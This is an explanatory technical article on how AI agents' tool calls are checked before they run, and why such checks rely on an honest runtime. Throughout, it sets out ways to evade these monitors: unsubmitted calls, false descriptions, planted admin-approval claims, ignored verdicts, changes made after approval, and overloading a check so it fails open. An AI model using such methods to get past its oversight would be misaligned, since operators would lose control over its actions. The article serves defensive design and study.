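# Who may call an AI agent's tool-use checks, and why trust in the calling runtime is an assumption

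## How a tool call is checked before it runs

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment, as well as writing text. The model only produces output, and a program around it, called the runtime or harness, turns that output into operations on real systems. Models sometimes misread their instructions, and outsiders can redirect them by planting text in an email or a web page, a technique called prompt injection. Many runtimes therefore submit each proposed action to a check, a component that judges the action before it runs.

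Some checks apply written rules, and others use safety classifiers, which are trained models that label an action safe or unsafe. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a check that combines 170 rules with a language model for ambiguous cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions of its coding agent on the Pro, Max and Team plans would route each tool call through a classifier instead of asking the user for approval.

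The runtime usually decides when to call the check, describes the action to it, and follows or ignores its answer. So if the runtime is faulty or hostile, even a check that is excellent at judging actions can protect nothing.

### One refund, from output to effect

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent. A customer writes that a parcel arrived damaged, and the agent ends up refunding 40 euros on order 1182. The path looks like this:

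1. The runtime sends the conversation to the model, along with a list of tools, the functions that the model may request.
2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments: here, a refund function with the order number 1182 and the amount 40. No money has moved.
3. The runtime holds the call and sends a description of it to a safety classifier. As the process that submits the action and receives the answer, the runtime is the caller of the check.
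4. The classifier returns its verdict, "allow". It could also have returned "block", or an instruction to send the case to a person.
5. The runtime reads the verdict and proceeds to the part of its code that runs the tool.
6. The runtime fetches a stored credential, a secret key that the shop obtained from its payment service, and sends the refund request with the key attached.
7. The payment service recognises the key and transfers 40 euros.

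Checks are possible because there is a gap between steps 2 and 6. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that a language model's output can affect the outside world only through an orchestrator (AWS's term for the runtime's role), so this is the natural place for control.

The weak spot is step 6, where the payment service receives a key, an order number and an amount. If the runtime had skipped steps 3 to 5, the service would have received the same message and paid the same 40 euros.

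In steps 4 and 5, the classifier is what security engineers call the decision point, because it reaches the verdict. The branch in the runtime's code is the enforcement point, because it stops the refund or lets it through. An error at either point can let a bad refund through. The enforcement point also needs a rule for when the classifier crashes or takes too long. In that case, a runtime that fails open allows the refund, and one that fails closed refuses it.

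Authentication and authorization are just as easy to confuse. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, separates them in the standard way: authentication establishes who is acting, and policies on actions constrain what that party may do. When the payment service checks the key, it authenticates the sender as someone who holds the shop's key. Whether that sender may refund 40 euros on this order is a question of authorization, and the key may well permit refunds on any order. The classifier's "allow" is also an authorization decision, but the payment service never sees it. Zhou and Zhang stress that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next.

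### Where the check can sit

The simplest place for a check is inside the runtime's own process. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open specification with accompanying software libraries, works this way. Microsoft describes a host program (the runtime) that loads the library and a file of policies, then calls the library at up to eight points in the agent's cycle, including just before a tool call. At each point, the host passes in a "snapshot" of the current context. The library evaluates the policy against the snapshot and returns allow, warn, deny or escalate, and the host applies the result. The snapshot must include any information about earlier events that the policy depends on. If the shop's runtime left out an earlier refund on order 1182, a rule against refunding twice could not detect the second refund.

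The specification extends a toolkit that Microsoft (2026) announced in April. Microsoft compared the toolkit's policy engine to an operating-system kernel, but the comparison is weaker for a library inside the runtime. Such a library normally shares its memory with the rest of the process, while processor hardware stops an ordinary program from overwriting the kernel.

Moving the check into a separate service gives it its own process and usually its own machine. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, offers this. Before each tool call the agent sends a web request to an outside threat-detection service, which may be the customer's own or Microsoft's (2026) Defender product. According to the Microsoft guide for developers of such services, the request contains:

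- the user's message, and optionally recent chat history and the outputs of earlier tools;
- the definition of the proposed tool and the values of its inputs;
- identifiers for the agent, its organisation and the conversation.

The input values for the refund would be the order number and the amount. The service replies with a field that is true to block the call and false to allow it.

The service only decides whether to allow the call. The agent still receives the answer and invokes or skips the tool, so enforcement remains with the agent. The check also fails open by default, so if no answer arrives within 1,000 milliseconds, the agent behaves as if the service had allowed the call. Microsoft's guide for administrators, which is preview documentation, includes a setting to block the call instead, but according to a later note in the same guide, the tool still runs after one second without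 a decision. A shop that relied on this check for refunds would want to test which happens.

The names given to a product's components can be misleading about where enforcement takes place. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a "firewall" for tool calls with a component called the gateway. A small library inside the agent's program catches the tool call in the model's response, sends its name and arguments to the gateway, and suspends execution until the gateway returns allow, block or pending. "Pending" sends the call to a human reviewer, and the library waits up to five minutes for a decision. The gateway blocked all 48 attacks in a suite assembled by its designers and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. But the agent's side still makes the call to the tool, so this gateway is a separate service in the same sense as the Copilot Studio one, and the paper's claims don't cover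 tool calls that bypass the library.

A check can instead run between the runtime and the tool. In AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the runtime sends its tool requests to a gateway, and a policy engine evaluates each request before the gateway lets it through to the tool. The decision and its enforcement both happen outside the agent's code. With a policy engine attached, the gateway refuses any request that no policy permits. Prohibitions override permissions. In AWS's example, one policy permits refunds under 500 and another forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order, so a refund of 40 euros on a recent order would be allowed.

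The same illustrations show why the source of a fact matters. In a related policy on discounts, the customer's tier comes from a signed token, so the model cannot invent it. The refund amount comes from the model's tool call, but this does little harm because the tool will pay the amount in the call. The order date in the 90-day rule is also a tool input, and a wrong date from the model would satisfy the rule unless something else compares it with the shop's records.

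### Advisory and mandatory checks

The classifier in the refund example is an advisory check because its verdict takes effect only if the caller follows it. The library in the runtime's process and the separate service are also advisory, however accurate they are. A check is mandatory if the action cannot take effect without its approval, whatever the caller does.

Advisory checks are useful when a prompt injection has misled the model but the runtime is working as its developers intended, because the runtime will act on a "block" and stop the refund. Most such products are designed for this situation. The difference between an advisory check and an enforced one matters when the runtime itself is buggy, badly configured or compromised. A compromised runtime is one whose code an attacker has altered, or in which an attacker is running code.

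A gateway can check only the tool calls that pass through it, and AWS limits its statement to the tool traffic that customers route through the gateway. If the shop's runtime keeps its own copy of the payment key, it can call the payment service directly and get a refund paid without the check. To prevent this, the shop could give the only key to the gateway, which would then send the refund itself. Alternatively, the payment service could require a permit, a signed approval for this one refund of 40 euros on order 1182, and verify the signature before paying.

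### What has to work for the check to hold

A system's trusted computing base is the set of all components whose failure would break a given security property. These components are called "trusted" because the property depends on them, whether or not they deserve trust. The set changes with the property, so it helps to state one. Here, the property is that the shop issues no refund without an "allow" for exactly that refund.

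For the setup with the classifier, the list includes the runtime, every library in its process, the operating system underneath, the classifier, the connection between the runtime and the classifier, and wherever the payment key is stored. It also includes each configuration source, meaning any file, variable, server or account from which the runtime or the check takes its settings, since one of those settings is the classifier's address. The model is not on the list, because the property holds whatever refunds the model proposes, as long as the other parts work correctly. (Whether the classifier allows the *right* refunds is a separate property, which depends on its accuracy.) If the gateway holds the only key, the list gains the gateway, its policies and its key store, and loses the runtime.

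Some designs list the parts they assume can be trusted. Yuan and colleagues treat the model as untrusted and both the library and the gateway as trusted. *Agenra* (2026) checks tool calls with a core program whose functions have mathematical proofs, but its trusted parts still include the compiler.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set the classic standard for a check that can be relied on in this way. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and its consultants worried that a legitimate user might write a program to subvert the machine from inside. They proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, must always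 be invoked, and must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to tool calls as a cycle. Let $s_k$ be the state before the call $t_k$. The monitor suspends the call and computes the state that would follow, $s' = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$, where $\Delta$ is a model of what the tool does. It then applies a policy $\Pi$ to $s'$. If $\Pi(s')$ is "Block", the monitor discards $s'$ and the state stays at $s_k$; otherwise the tool runs and $s'$ becomes the new state. In the shop, $s_k$ might record 0 euros refunded on order 1182 and $s'$ would record 40. A repeat of the same call would start from 40 and project 80, and a policy that caps refunds at the order's price could block it. This check assumes that the call waits for the monitor, which Anderson's requirements are meant to ensure.

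The check would be tamper-proof if nobody who can influence the agent could alter the classifier, its rules, the verdict on its way back, or the code that acts on the verdict in step 5. That code is easy to overlook because it belongs to the runtime, not the security product.

To be always invoked, the check would have to run on every refund, including one that the agent issues through a script it has written or through a second agent. *Kairos* (2026) notes that monitors at the layer where a runtime dispatches tools see only the actions that an agent declares, and *guardscope* (2026) compares eight control designs over twelve paths that an action can take. A product's settings can also leave gaps. Microsoft states that Copilot Studio's older "classic" agents skip the outside check. Anderson concluded that any programs that can run with the monitor suspended are part of the security apparatus,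 so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. This rule applies to the shop's runtime, which can skip the classifier.

Anderson's requirement of complete analysis is hardest for a safety classifier to meet, because no test suite covers every action that someone might describe to it. In Anthropic's study of its own product, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands and let 116 through, while paid human testers who saw the same commands stopped 143. Rules are easier to verify. Cedar, the language of the AWS refund policies, has no loops, and a tool can prove that a set of policies never permits a given action. However, the proof covers only the policies, and Anderson's requirement applies to the whole mechanism that enforces them.

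He gave the example of a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system performed input and output for the program with that confinement switched off, so the monitor was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. An agent's runtime is in much the same position because it acts for an untrusted model, using a payment key that the model does not have.

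Anderson also stated that the concept presupposes positive identification of all users and protected communications with them. He wrote that networked computers accepted one another's messages as valid on the "questionable basis" that the other machine was reliable, and that a malicious user who controlled one node might compromise all the rest. The classifier in the refund example is in the same position as the receiving computer. It receives a message describing a refund of 40 euros on order 1182. The message may carry a token, as in Copilot Studio, that ties the sender to a registered application. It does not carry attestation, which is signed evidence, rooted in hardware, of which code the sending machine has loaded, so the classifier cannot verify what code the sender is running.

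## What a check takes on trust from its caller

Because the classifier in the refund example depends on the runtime both for its information and for enforcement, even a correct verdict prevents harm only if the runtime does five things:

1. It submits every action that the check is meant to judge.
2. It describes each action truthfully.
3. It supplies honest context, such as who asked for the action and what the agent has already done.
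4. It obeys the verdict.
5. It runs exactly the action that the check judged.

An attacker can break any of these conditions, but so can an ordinary bug.

### How each condition fails

Suppose the payment service is slow to answer the request for 40 euros, and the runtime's networking code sends the request again. A programmer wrote that retry code before the shop had a classifier, so it doesn't call the classifier again. If the service had already processed the first request and doesn't recognise the duplicate, the customer receives 80 euros, even though the classifier checked only one refund and judged it correctly.

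A description is inaccurate when a tool does more than the runtime's record of it states. Suppose the shop's refund function also issues a 20-euro voucher, but the description sent to the classifier mentions only the 40-euro refund. The classifier approves 40 euros and the shop gives away 60. The designers of *Agenra*, the check with a mathematically proved core, produced this kind of fault in a test by registering a batch tool with fewer effects than it had. The monitor let through a deletion that the registration did not mention. The proofs could not prevent this, because the core relies on the application to declare each tool's effects correctly.

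The wording of a description also matters, at least when a language model is the judge. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) models an adversary who changes only the text the judge reads, not the action or its harmfulness. In one experiment, Ray added a 16-token claim of prior approval by an administrator to 35 descriptions of harmful goals. The share of harmful goals missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judge models, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. The descriptions were short instructions with no executable call behind them, so the experiment measures how easily wording sways a judge, not how often real attacks succeed. But a runtime has much more freedom than the adversary in that experiment, because it writes the whole description.

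Context is harder to get right than it looks. An agent might open a courier's tracking page that contains the sentence "refund this order". The runtime should label that sentence as website text. If a bug labels it as a customer message instead, the customer will appear to have requested a refund, and the classifier could reasonably allow it.

Ray also tested how much a verdict can depend on that label, using 123 pairs of tool calls. The action and instruction were identical within each pair, but one version attributed the instruction to a trusted user and the other to untrusted tool output. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the tool-output version the higher risk score in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56% for a 3-billion-parameter judge and 50%, which is chance, for a much smaller one. A good judge should use the label, but this means a wrong label from the runtime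 will mislead the best of these judges the most.

The runtime can also receive a correct "block" verdict and run the tool anyway. A team might start with a trial period in which the runtime only records the verdicts, and then forget to turn enforcement on. Or the runtime might attach the check as a callback, a function that an agent framework calls at a set moment, and the framework might ignore the callback's refusal. *Agenra* requires framework callbacks to pass a rejection on, so that the tool doesn't run.

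Finally, the action can change after the verdict. Suppose the model generates a call to refund 40 euros and the classifier approves it. A helper function then multiplies the amount by 100, because an older version of the payment service took amounts in cents. The current version takes euros, so it pays out 4,000 euros. The description was accurate when the classifier checked it, but the action changed before it ran, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. An attacker inside the runtime could make the same change on purpose. In both cases, the classifier's log would show an approved refund of 40 euros.

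One way to narrow this gap is to build the description and the call from the same stored data. In *Agenra*, the model refers to stored values by handles, and the surrounding code looks up the values, which cannot change once stored. An optional human approval covers one operation with its exact arguments, so an edited message needs a new approval. The design still depends on its Python code running exactly what the proved core has checked.

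### A simple model for accidental faults

For accidental faults, a short formula shows how the conditions combine. Take all the harmful actions that the runtime would carry out if there were no check. Then

$$\text{share stopped} = s \times d \times o$$

where $s$ is the share of harmful actions that the runtime submits, $d$ is the share of those that the check detects, and $o$ is the share of blocking verdicts that the runtime obeys. False descriptions and bad context lower $d$. The refund that grew from 40 to 4,000 euros lowers $s$, since the runtime never submitted a refund of 4,000 euros.

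Suppose, for illustration, that $s = 0.70$, $d = 0.95$ and $o = 1$. The share stopped is then $0.70 \times 0.95 \times 1 = 0.665$. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 300 never reach the check, the check misses 35 of the remaining 700, and the runtime stops 665. A perfect detector would raise the share stopped only to 0.70, while submitting 90% of harmful actions to the existing detector would raise it to 0.855.

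The multiplication is exact if $d is measured on the harmful actions that the runtime actually submits, and $o$ on the blocking verdicts that it receives. In practice, $d$ tends to come from a benchmark and $s$ from a code review. Multiplying those figures assumes that whether an action reaches the check is independent of how hard it is to detect, and that whether the runtime obeys a verdict is independent of both.

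A review can also easily measure the wrong $s$. It might find that 70% of *all* tool calls reach the check. But if most harmful actions take unchecked routes and only 20% reach the check, the share of harmful actions stopped is $0.20 \times 0.95 = 0.19$.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a harmful action gets through. If an agent makes three harmful attempts, each with an independent 0.665 chance of being stopped, the chance that the runtime stops all three is about 0.29. Ray generalizes this to $H$ harmful steps, each with an independent miss rate of $\beta$, where the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - (1-\beta)^H$.

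Blocking can also change what the agent does next, so a detection rate measured without blocking may not hold once the check starts to block. Ray gives a theoretical example of two systems that behave identically until the first block, after which one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Ray also reran 389 tasks with and without a check. With a strict check, 34 attacks that had succeeded without it failed, but five succeeded only with the check in place. With a more lenient check, 29 attacks failed that had succeeded without it and 22 succeeded only with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Ray takes the extra attacks as proof that the check's decisions changed what the agent did.

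None of these figures applies to a hostile runtime. An attacker who controls the runtime can submit nothing to the check, which makes $s$ zero, describe every refund as a harmless lookup, which can bring $d$ to zero, or ignore every "block", which makes $o$ zero. Any one of these is enough to defeat the check. The attacker can also leave the averages almost unchanged by submitting a year of ordinary refunds honestly and skipping the check only once, for a fraudulent refund.

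Ray proves a bound that makes a related point. Suppose someone has tuned a judge on honest descriptions so that at most a share $\delta$ of the agent's runs turns out unsafe. If an adversary can then alter the judge's view, the guarantee weakens to

$$\min\{1,\ \delta + H\bar{\eta}\}$$

where $\bar{\eta}$ is the largest increase in the miss rate that the adversary can cause at any one step. With $\bar{\eta} = 0.2$ and five steps, the bound is already 1, which guarantees nothing. And Ray's adversary works within a fixed budget of edits, which a hostile runtime doesn't have.

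### A check that states its assumption

*AgentTrust*, which appeared in May 2026, is more open than most about where it needs an honest caller. Before each tool call the runtime fills in an action record with seven fields. For the refund, they might read:

- type of action: API call (one of eleven categories);
- tool: the refund function;
- description: "refund order 1182, parcel damaged";
- parameters: order 1182, amount 40;
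- raw payload: the text of the request to the payment service;
- session identifier, which is optional and comes from the caller;
- time of the request.

No field carries evidence of who sent the record, or of what the tool will do once it runs.

The software first decodes disguised shell commands by rewriting their text, without executing anything. It then compares the decoded text with 42 risk patterns and its 170 rules, and searches the session's history for seven known sequences of steps, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it out. If the rules leave a case ambiguous, an optional language-model judge assesses it. The software returns one of four verdicts, with a risk level, a confidence score and an explanation. "Allow" and "warn" let the action run, "block" refuses it, and "review" passes it to a person or to a second policy. Most of the default rules concern files, commands,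 networks and credentials, so the shop would have to write its own rule about refund size.

The paper's threat model treats the agent as "partially trusted". The agent is not malicious by design, but it may plan too eagerly, invent file paths, misread an instruction or follow injected text. The interceptor, the component that runs the check, sits in the same process as the runtime. The paper assumes that the interceptor is trustworthy and that the runtime can catch each tool call and present it as a typed record before execution. An "attacker who already controls the runtime is out of scope" because, as the limitations section explains, a malicious runtime can skip the check. Enforcement against such a runtime would need a different kind of deployment.

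Within those limits, the rules alone gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios and in 96.7% of a further 630. Chenglin Yang, the paper's sole author, cautions that the larger set was not a zero-shot test, because some of its scenarios had been used to build the rules. Yang wrote the set after freezing an earlier version of the rules, but when a scenario exposed a gap, Yang added a rule and kept the scenario in the test. The paper's comparison with other systems gives 95.4% for the same 630 scenarios. Yang also labeled the set of 300, so accuracy there measures agreement with how one person applied a written guide.

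For the formula above, the miss rate is more useful than overall accuracy, which also counts safe actions. *AgentTrust* let through 5.4% of the 129 scenarios labelled "block" in the smaller set and 6.4% of the 344 in the larger one, so $d$ would be roughly 0.95 or 0.94. When a language model also reviewed everything the rules did not block, the miss rates fell to 0.8% and 0.3%, but false alarms on safe actions rose from 2.3% to 9.0% in the smaller set and from 2.1% to 4.8% in the larger. If the shop's runtime submitted only 70% of harmful actions, cutting the miss rate from 5.4% to 0.8% would raise the share stopped from 0.66 to 0.69.

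Neither accuracy figure measures resistance to a dishonest caller, because the benchmark doesn't include one. The test program builds each record from a scenario file, submits it, and compares the verdict with the label. It never omits or misreports an action. No tool runs afterwards, so the benchmark can't test whether a caller would ignore the verdict or run a different action from the one checked.

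The tests hardly cover context either. The test program cleared the session between scenarios, so switching off the session tracker changed neither score. The decoder did help with the disguised commands, which appeared in about 95 of the 630 scenarios. Without it, misses in the larger set rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. Decoding helps when the disguised command is the one that will run, but a dishonest runtime can submit a clear, harmless command and run another.

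### Whether the model has to ask for the check

*AgentTrust* is also available as a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and the paper says any compatible agent can adopt it in minutes. If the model must choose to call the check, meeting the submission condition depends on the model as well as the runtime.

Under MCP, the runtime receives a list of tools from each server and passes it to the model. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that the protocol has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before it runs. Connecting another server therefore adds tools to the model's list but does not put that server between the model and other servers' tools. A safety check that is just another tool on the list runs only if the model calls it, and injected text may lead the model to issue a refund without doing so.

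Developers can avoid this by having the runtime's own code call the check before every tool call, or by making the checking server the only route to the refund tool. The paper does not describe the server's tools or where the server sits, so it is unclear which arrangement applies. The shop should assume that the check is optional until it has seen the check block a refund that the model never submitted to it.

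### When no verdict arrives

A check also needs a sensible response when it cannot reach a verdict. If the language-model judge behind *AgentTrust* fails because of a missing key, a timeout, an error or an unreadable reply, the software returns "review" with medium risk and a confidence of 0.3, the lowest score it gives. It does the same when its own code raises an error. Five automated tests cover these two failures. The check fails closed, because "review" does not permit execution and the action waits for a person or a second policy.

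During an hour-long outage, the shop's ambiguous refunds would pile up for the staff. Refunds that the rules clearly allow would still go through, because the software consults the judge only about the ambiguous ones. By default, Copilot Studio lets an action run if its outside check doesn't answer within a second, so refunds would go through without being judged and customers would notice nothing.

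Which outcome is worse depends on the action. Looking up an order's status without a verdict does little harm, but the shop may never recover a payment that went to a thief. If 2% of requests get no answer and the runtime fails open, then by the formula $d$ falls from 0.95 to about 0.93, provided the failures are random. If an attacker can cause the failures, $d$ is zero for as long as they last.

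A fail-safe rule inside the check is also limited to errors that the check's own code can catch. If the library doesn't load, nothing returns "review", and the runtime's default behavior determines whether the action runs. The rule doesn't help either if a developer writes the runtime to stop only on "block", because that runtime would carry out every action marked "review". It is safer for the runtime to carry out an action only on an explicit "allow" or "warn", and to treat any other answer, or no answer, as a refusal.

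### What other designs assume

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that developers can embed in a larger program, such as an editor. The runtime itself decides whether to allow a call, deny it or ask for confirmation, and it refuses malformed calls and unknown tools. The caller and the check are therefore parts of the same program. The table compares Agentao's stated assumptions with those of three designs already mentioned.

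| Design | What has to work correctly | What may be wrong or hostile | What the design leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentTrust* | The runtime and the interceptor inside it | The model's proposals and outside content | An attacker who controls the runtime |
| Agentao, from Jin and colleagues | The surrounding program, the runtime's enforcement code and the operating system | The model's plans, tool outputs and plugin descriptions | A fully compromised host system, kernel or user account |
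| *Agenra* | The monitor, the path from monitor to tool, and the application's declarations about tools and data | A model that deliberately proposes forbidden calls | Other Python code in the same process; rules missing from the policy |
| *Kairos* | The host machine, the isolation layer and the monitor | The entire agent | Escape from the isolation layer, covert channels and loss of service |

*Agenra* comes closest to stating all five conditions. It assumes that every relevant send and write passes through a point the monitor covers, that tools have only their declared effects, and that the labels on data are faithful. The code around the core must also respect a refusal and run exactly what the core approved. Proving the core doesn't remove any of these conditions, but it makes them easier to identify.

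The runtime is on the trusted side in every row except the last. *Kairos* can treat the whole agent as untrusted because it runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks what comes out. It therefore doesn't rely on the runtime to follow the rules, but it still relies on some of the context being honest. The monitor decides whether an action is *authorized* by tracking where data came from, and it assumes that the agent does not deliberately transform values to hide their origin. If the agent does, the monitor can still hold back an action, but it may be wrong about which actions to release.

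Jin and colleagues offer a practical way to detect accidental faults. Their design requires each tool call that runs to leave a record of the decision, then of the start, then of the end. If the shop logged refunds this way, it could count those that started without an earlier decision, and so find part of the gap in $s$. A hostile runtime could defeat this method by adding false decision records, because it writes the log itself.

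### The case for checking inside the runtime

The runtime is still often a sensible place for a check. It already has the conversation, the results of earlier tools and the full arguments of the proposed call, so a check there can identify the call as a refund on order 1182. A monitor further out may have only a network request to inspect. *AgentTrust* gives the example of an agent that leaks a customer database through a web connection that its sandbox permits. The sandbox is working correctly, and stopping the leak requires interpreting the contents of the request.

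Speed seems to be a weak reason to run checks inside the agent. The rules in *AgentTrust* took a median of 1.72 milliseconds on the smaller benchmark, against 1,345 for a language model acting as the judge, a difference that matters for an agent making several calls a second. But *Kairos*, which works from outside the agent, adds only about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. The tests used different machines and measured different things, so the comparison is good only to an order of magnitude, but it suggests that most of the delay comes from consulting a language model, wherever the check runs.

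The best argument is that many harmful actions are mistakes by the model. If the agent misreads "I was charged 40 euros twice" and proposes to refund the whole order, an ordinary runtime will mostly meet the five conditions, and the outcome depends on the accuracy of the check. *AgentTrust* goes further, asserting that accidental harm is the most common kind of agent incident. It cites two test suites for this, which can show how agents fail in a laboratory but do not count incidents in the field, so the claim may be right but needs better evidence.

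Yang advises users to keep sandboxes, audit logs, human review of irreversible actions, and credentials with as few powers as possible, in addition to the check. For the shop, such a credential could be a payment key that cannot refund more than 100 euros at a time. The payment service would then refuse the 4,000-euro refund, even though the classifier had approved one for 40 euros.

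## Establishing who is calling the check

So far, only the shop's own runtime has called the classifier. But if the classifier runs as a separate service, any program that can reach its address can send it a description of a refund. Unless the service authenticates its callers, it will evaluate and record requests from unknown programs just as it does requests from the runtime.

### What goes wrong when anyone can call

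Leaving a check open to any caller does indirect damage, because a verdict alone doesn't move money. A stranger who obtains an "allow" for a refund still needs the payment key to issue it.

When someone sends a check false requests in an agent's name, the agent's record becomes false too. Microsoft tells Copilot Studio administrators that they can use the logs of outside checks to track attempted breaches, identify vulnerable agents and refine policies. If a stranger submitted 500 invented refunds in the name of the shop's agent, the staff might shut down an agent that was working properly or tighten a policy that didn't need it. The Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source layer from Microsoft that checks tool calls, also keeps a trust score from 0 to 1,000 for each agent, which falls when the agent violates a policy. The toolkit gives each agent a cryptographic identity as well, without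 which a stranger could lower the agent's score.

False requests also use up capacity. Suppose the classifier can judge 20 requests a second, and the runtime and a stranger together send 30. The queue grows by 10 requests every second, so a request that arrives after two seconds has 20 ahead of it and waits a full second. After a wait that long, a Copilot Studio agent by default runs the tool without a verdict, so overloading the classifier would disable the check.

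Explanations can reveal the policy. An example reply from Microsoft gives a noncompliant address in the BCC field as the reason for blocking an email. *AgentTrust* lists the identifier of every rule that fired. Developers need this information, but it shows strangers what the rules are. An open check also lets anyone try inputs freely until one passes.

### Why a history needs an owner

When a verdict depends on earlier actions, a false request can change the verdict on a later, genuine one. *AgentTrust* looks for seven sequences, including read-encode-send, in a history stored under the optional session identifier. Each sequence has a minimum number of steps that must match in order before AgentTrust raises an alert and increases the action's risk level.

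Suppose the shop ran this software as a shared service for two runtimes, one handling refunds and one making nightly backups. The backup runtime's job includes reading customer records and encoding them. If a bug makes both runtimes use the session identifier "1", the refund runtime's next web request may complete the sequence and look like data theft. A hostile caller could cause the same false alarm deliberately. Missing a real theft is worse, and this can happen if a caller uses a new identifier for every step, because no sequence is ever completed.

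The optional language-model judge also relies on the identifier. If less than 20% of the text has changed since the session's last request, and all the changes are at the end, the judge receives only the new text and a summary of its previous verdict. This saves money in long conversations. But if two callers share an identifier, the verdict on one caller's request can influence the verdict on the other's.

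The paper assumes a single runtime, where these problems do not arise, but they would if a team moved the same code to a shared service. The service can fix them by storing each history under a pair $(c, \sigma)$, where $c$ is the caller's identity, taken from its credential, and $\sigma$ is the session identifier. This keeps the two sessions named "1" separate. A runtime could still split its own history across many session identifiers, so the service might also keep one history per caller across all sessions. However, mixing unrelated conversations would cause more false alarms.

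### Four identities in one request

"Who is calling?" can have several correct answers. In the shop, there are four identities to keep apart.

| Identity | In the shop | Evidence that a check could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime process | The program that submits refunds | A key, a certificate or an operating-system account |
| Agent | The support agent, as distinct from a stock-ordering agent in the same runtime | A credential issued to that agent, or the word of an authenticated runtime |
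| User | The customer who wrote about order 1182 | A signed token from the shop's login service |
| Operator | The employee who may change the refund policy | A staff login with its own permissions |

Copilot Studio handles these identities separately when it calls an outside check. According to Microsoft, the request has the application's token in its header and the identifiers in its body. The user's identifier is optional, presumably because an event can start an agent without a person. The token authenticates the application, but Copilot Studio fills in the identifiers, so they are only as reliable as it is. The request does not include the operator, who signs in to an administration site, where Microsoft requires the Power Platform Administrator role to connect an agent to a check.

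The model should supply none of the four. Suppose the refund tool had an argument called "requested by". A customer could write "I am the store manager", and the model might fill in "manager", because it has only the text to rely on. The runtime is a better source because it can read the agent's identity from its own settings and the customer's from the login session. It can attach both after the model has produced the tool call, and overwrite anything the model wrote in those fields. It can do the same with the session identifier.

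### Asking for a verdict and changing the rules

The runtime needs permission to request verdicts, but not to change the check. If it could change the check, injected text could get the agent to run a command with the runtime's credentials and loosen the refund policy. The check would then approve almost anything, even while working correctly.

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, separates permission to apply a check from permission to change it. Its guardrails are stored sets of safeguards, such as filters for harmful content and personal data. AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists one set of permissions for creating, updating and deleting guardrails and another for applying them. A program that uses a guardrail without a Bedrock model needs only the permission to apply it. An operator can also attach an access policy to the guardrail itself. According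 to AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails*, such a policy can only allow others to apply the guardrail and read its configuration, so an operator cannot accidentally use it to let them edit the guardrail.

A newer Bedrock operation is flexible and convenient for developers, but it gives the caller much of the operator's job. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes this operation, InvokeGuardrailChecks, in which the caller lists the safeguards it wants in each request, receives numeric scores, and decides what to do with them. AWS's *Set up permissions* explains that because there is no stored guardrail, an operator cannot tie the permission to one, but can restrict who calls the operation. The shop's runtime could ask only for the hate-speech filter before issuing a refund, and it would get a clean score.

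Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that many services consult for authorization decisions. It needs more care because one web interface both answers queries and manages policies. OPA's *Security* guide states that authentication and authorization are both off by default. However, OPA listens only on its own machine unless an operator changes that, so by default only local programs can reach it. For a stricter setup, the guide gives a policy that lets clients request only the default decision. Limiting a client to one path of the data interface does not limit its access to the separate query and compile interfaces, which can evaluate any document.

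### The confused deputy

Even when the runtime is authenticated and the policy is protected, the check can approve the wrong refund. Suppose a customer asks the agent to refund order 2047, which belongs to someone else. The customer cannot move the shop's money, but the runtime can. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* defines this kind of situation, known as a confused deputy problem, as one in which an entity without permission for an action can coerce a more privileged entity into performing it. Here the runtime is the deputy, and all its requests carry the same valid credential, no matter who asked for the refund.

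To catch this, the check must compare the customer's identity from the login service with the order's owner from the shop's records. AWS uses a similar fix between its own services. When Bedrock takes on a customer's role to run a job, the customer's policy can require that the request come from a particular account or, more narrowly, from particular jobs in that account.

Sending the user's identity helps only if the check uses it. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* describes an outside check that analyses the tool's name and inputs but not the conversation or the other context that Copilot Studio sends. That check might catch a suspicious email address, but it would treat a refund on order 2047 the same way whichever customer had asked for it.

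A shared check can also become a confused deputy. If it serves several shops and can read all their histories, one shop's runtime might name another shop's session and receive a verdict that reveals something about that session. Using the caller's authenticated identity to look up histories prevents this too.

### Callers on the same machine

When the check and the runtime share a machine, the operating system can identify the caller. On Linux and similar systems, two programs can communicate through a Unix domain socket, a connection point that appears as a file. When the runtime connects, the check requests the caller's process number and user account, known as peer credentials, from the operating system. An ordinary program cannot forge these credentials because the kernel supplies them, and there is no key to steal or message to replay.

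Peer credentials identify only the calling account, so every program under that account passes. When an agent writes and runs scripts, they often run under the same account as the runtime, so the shop would need separate accounts for the runtime and the agent's scripts. Checking the process number adds little, because the system reuses numbers. The method adds almost no delay, but it works only on one machine, and an attacker with administrator rights can act as any account.

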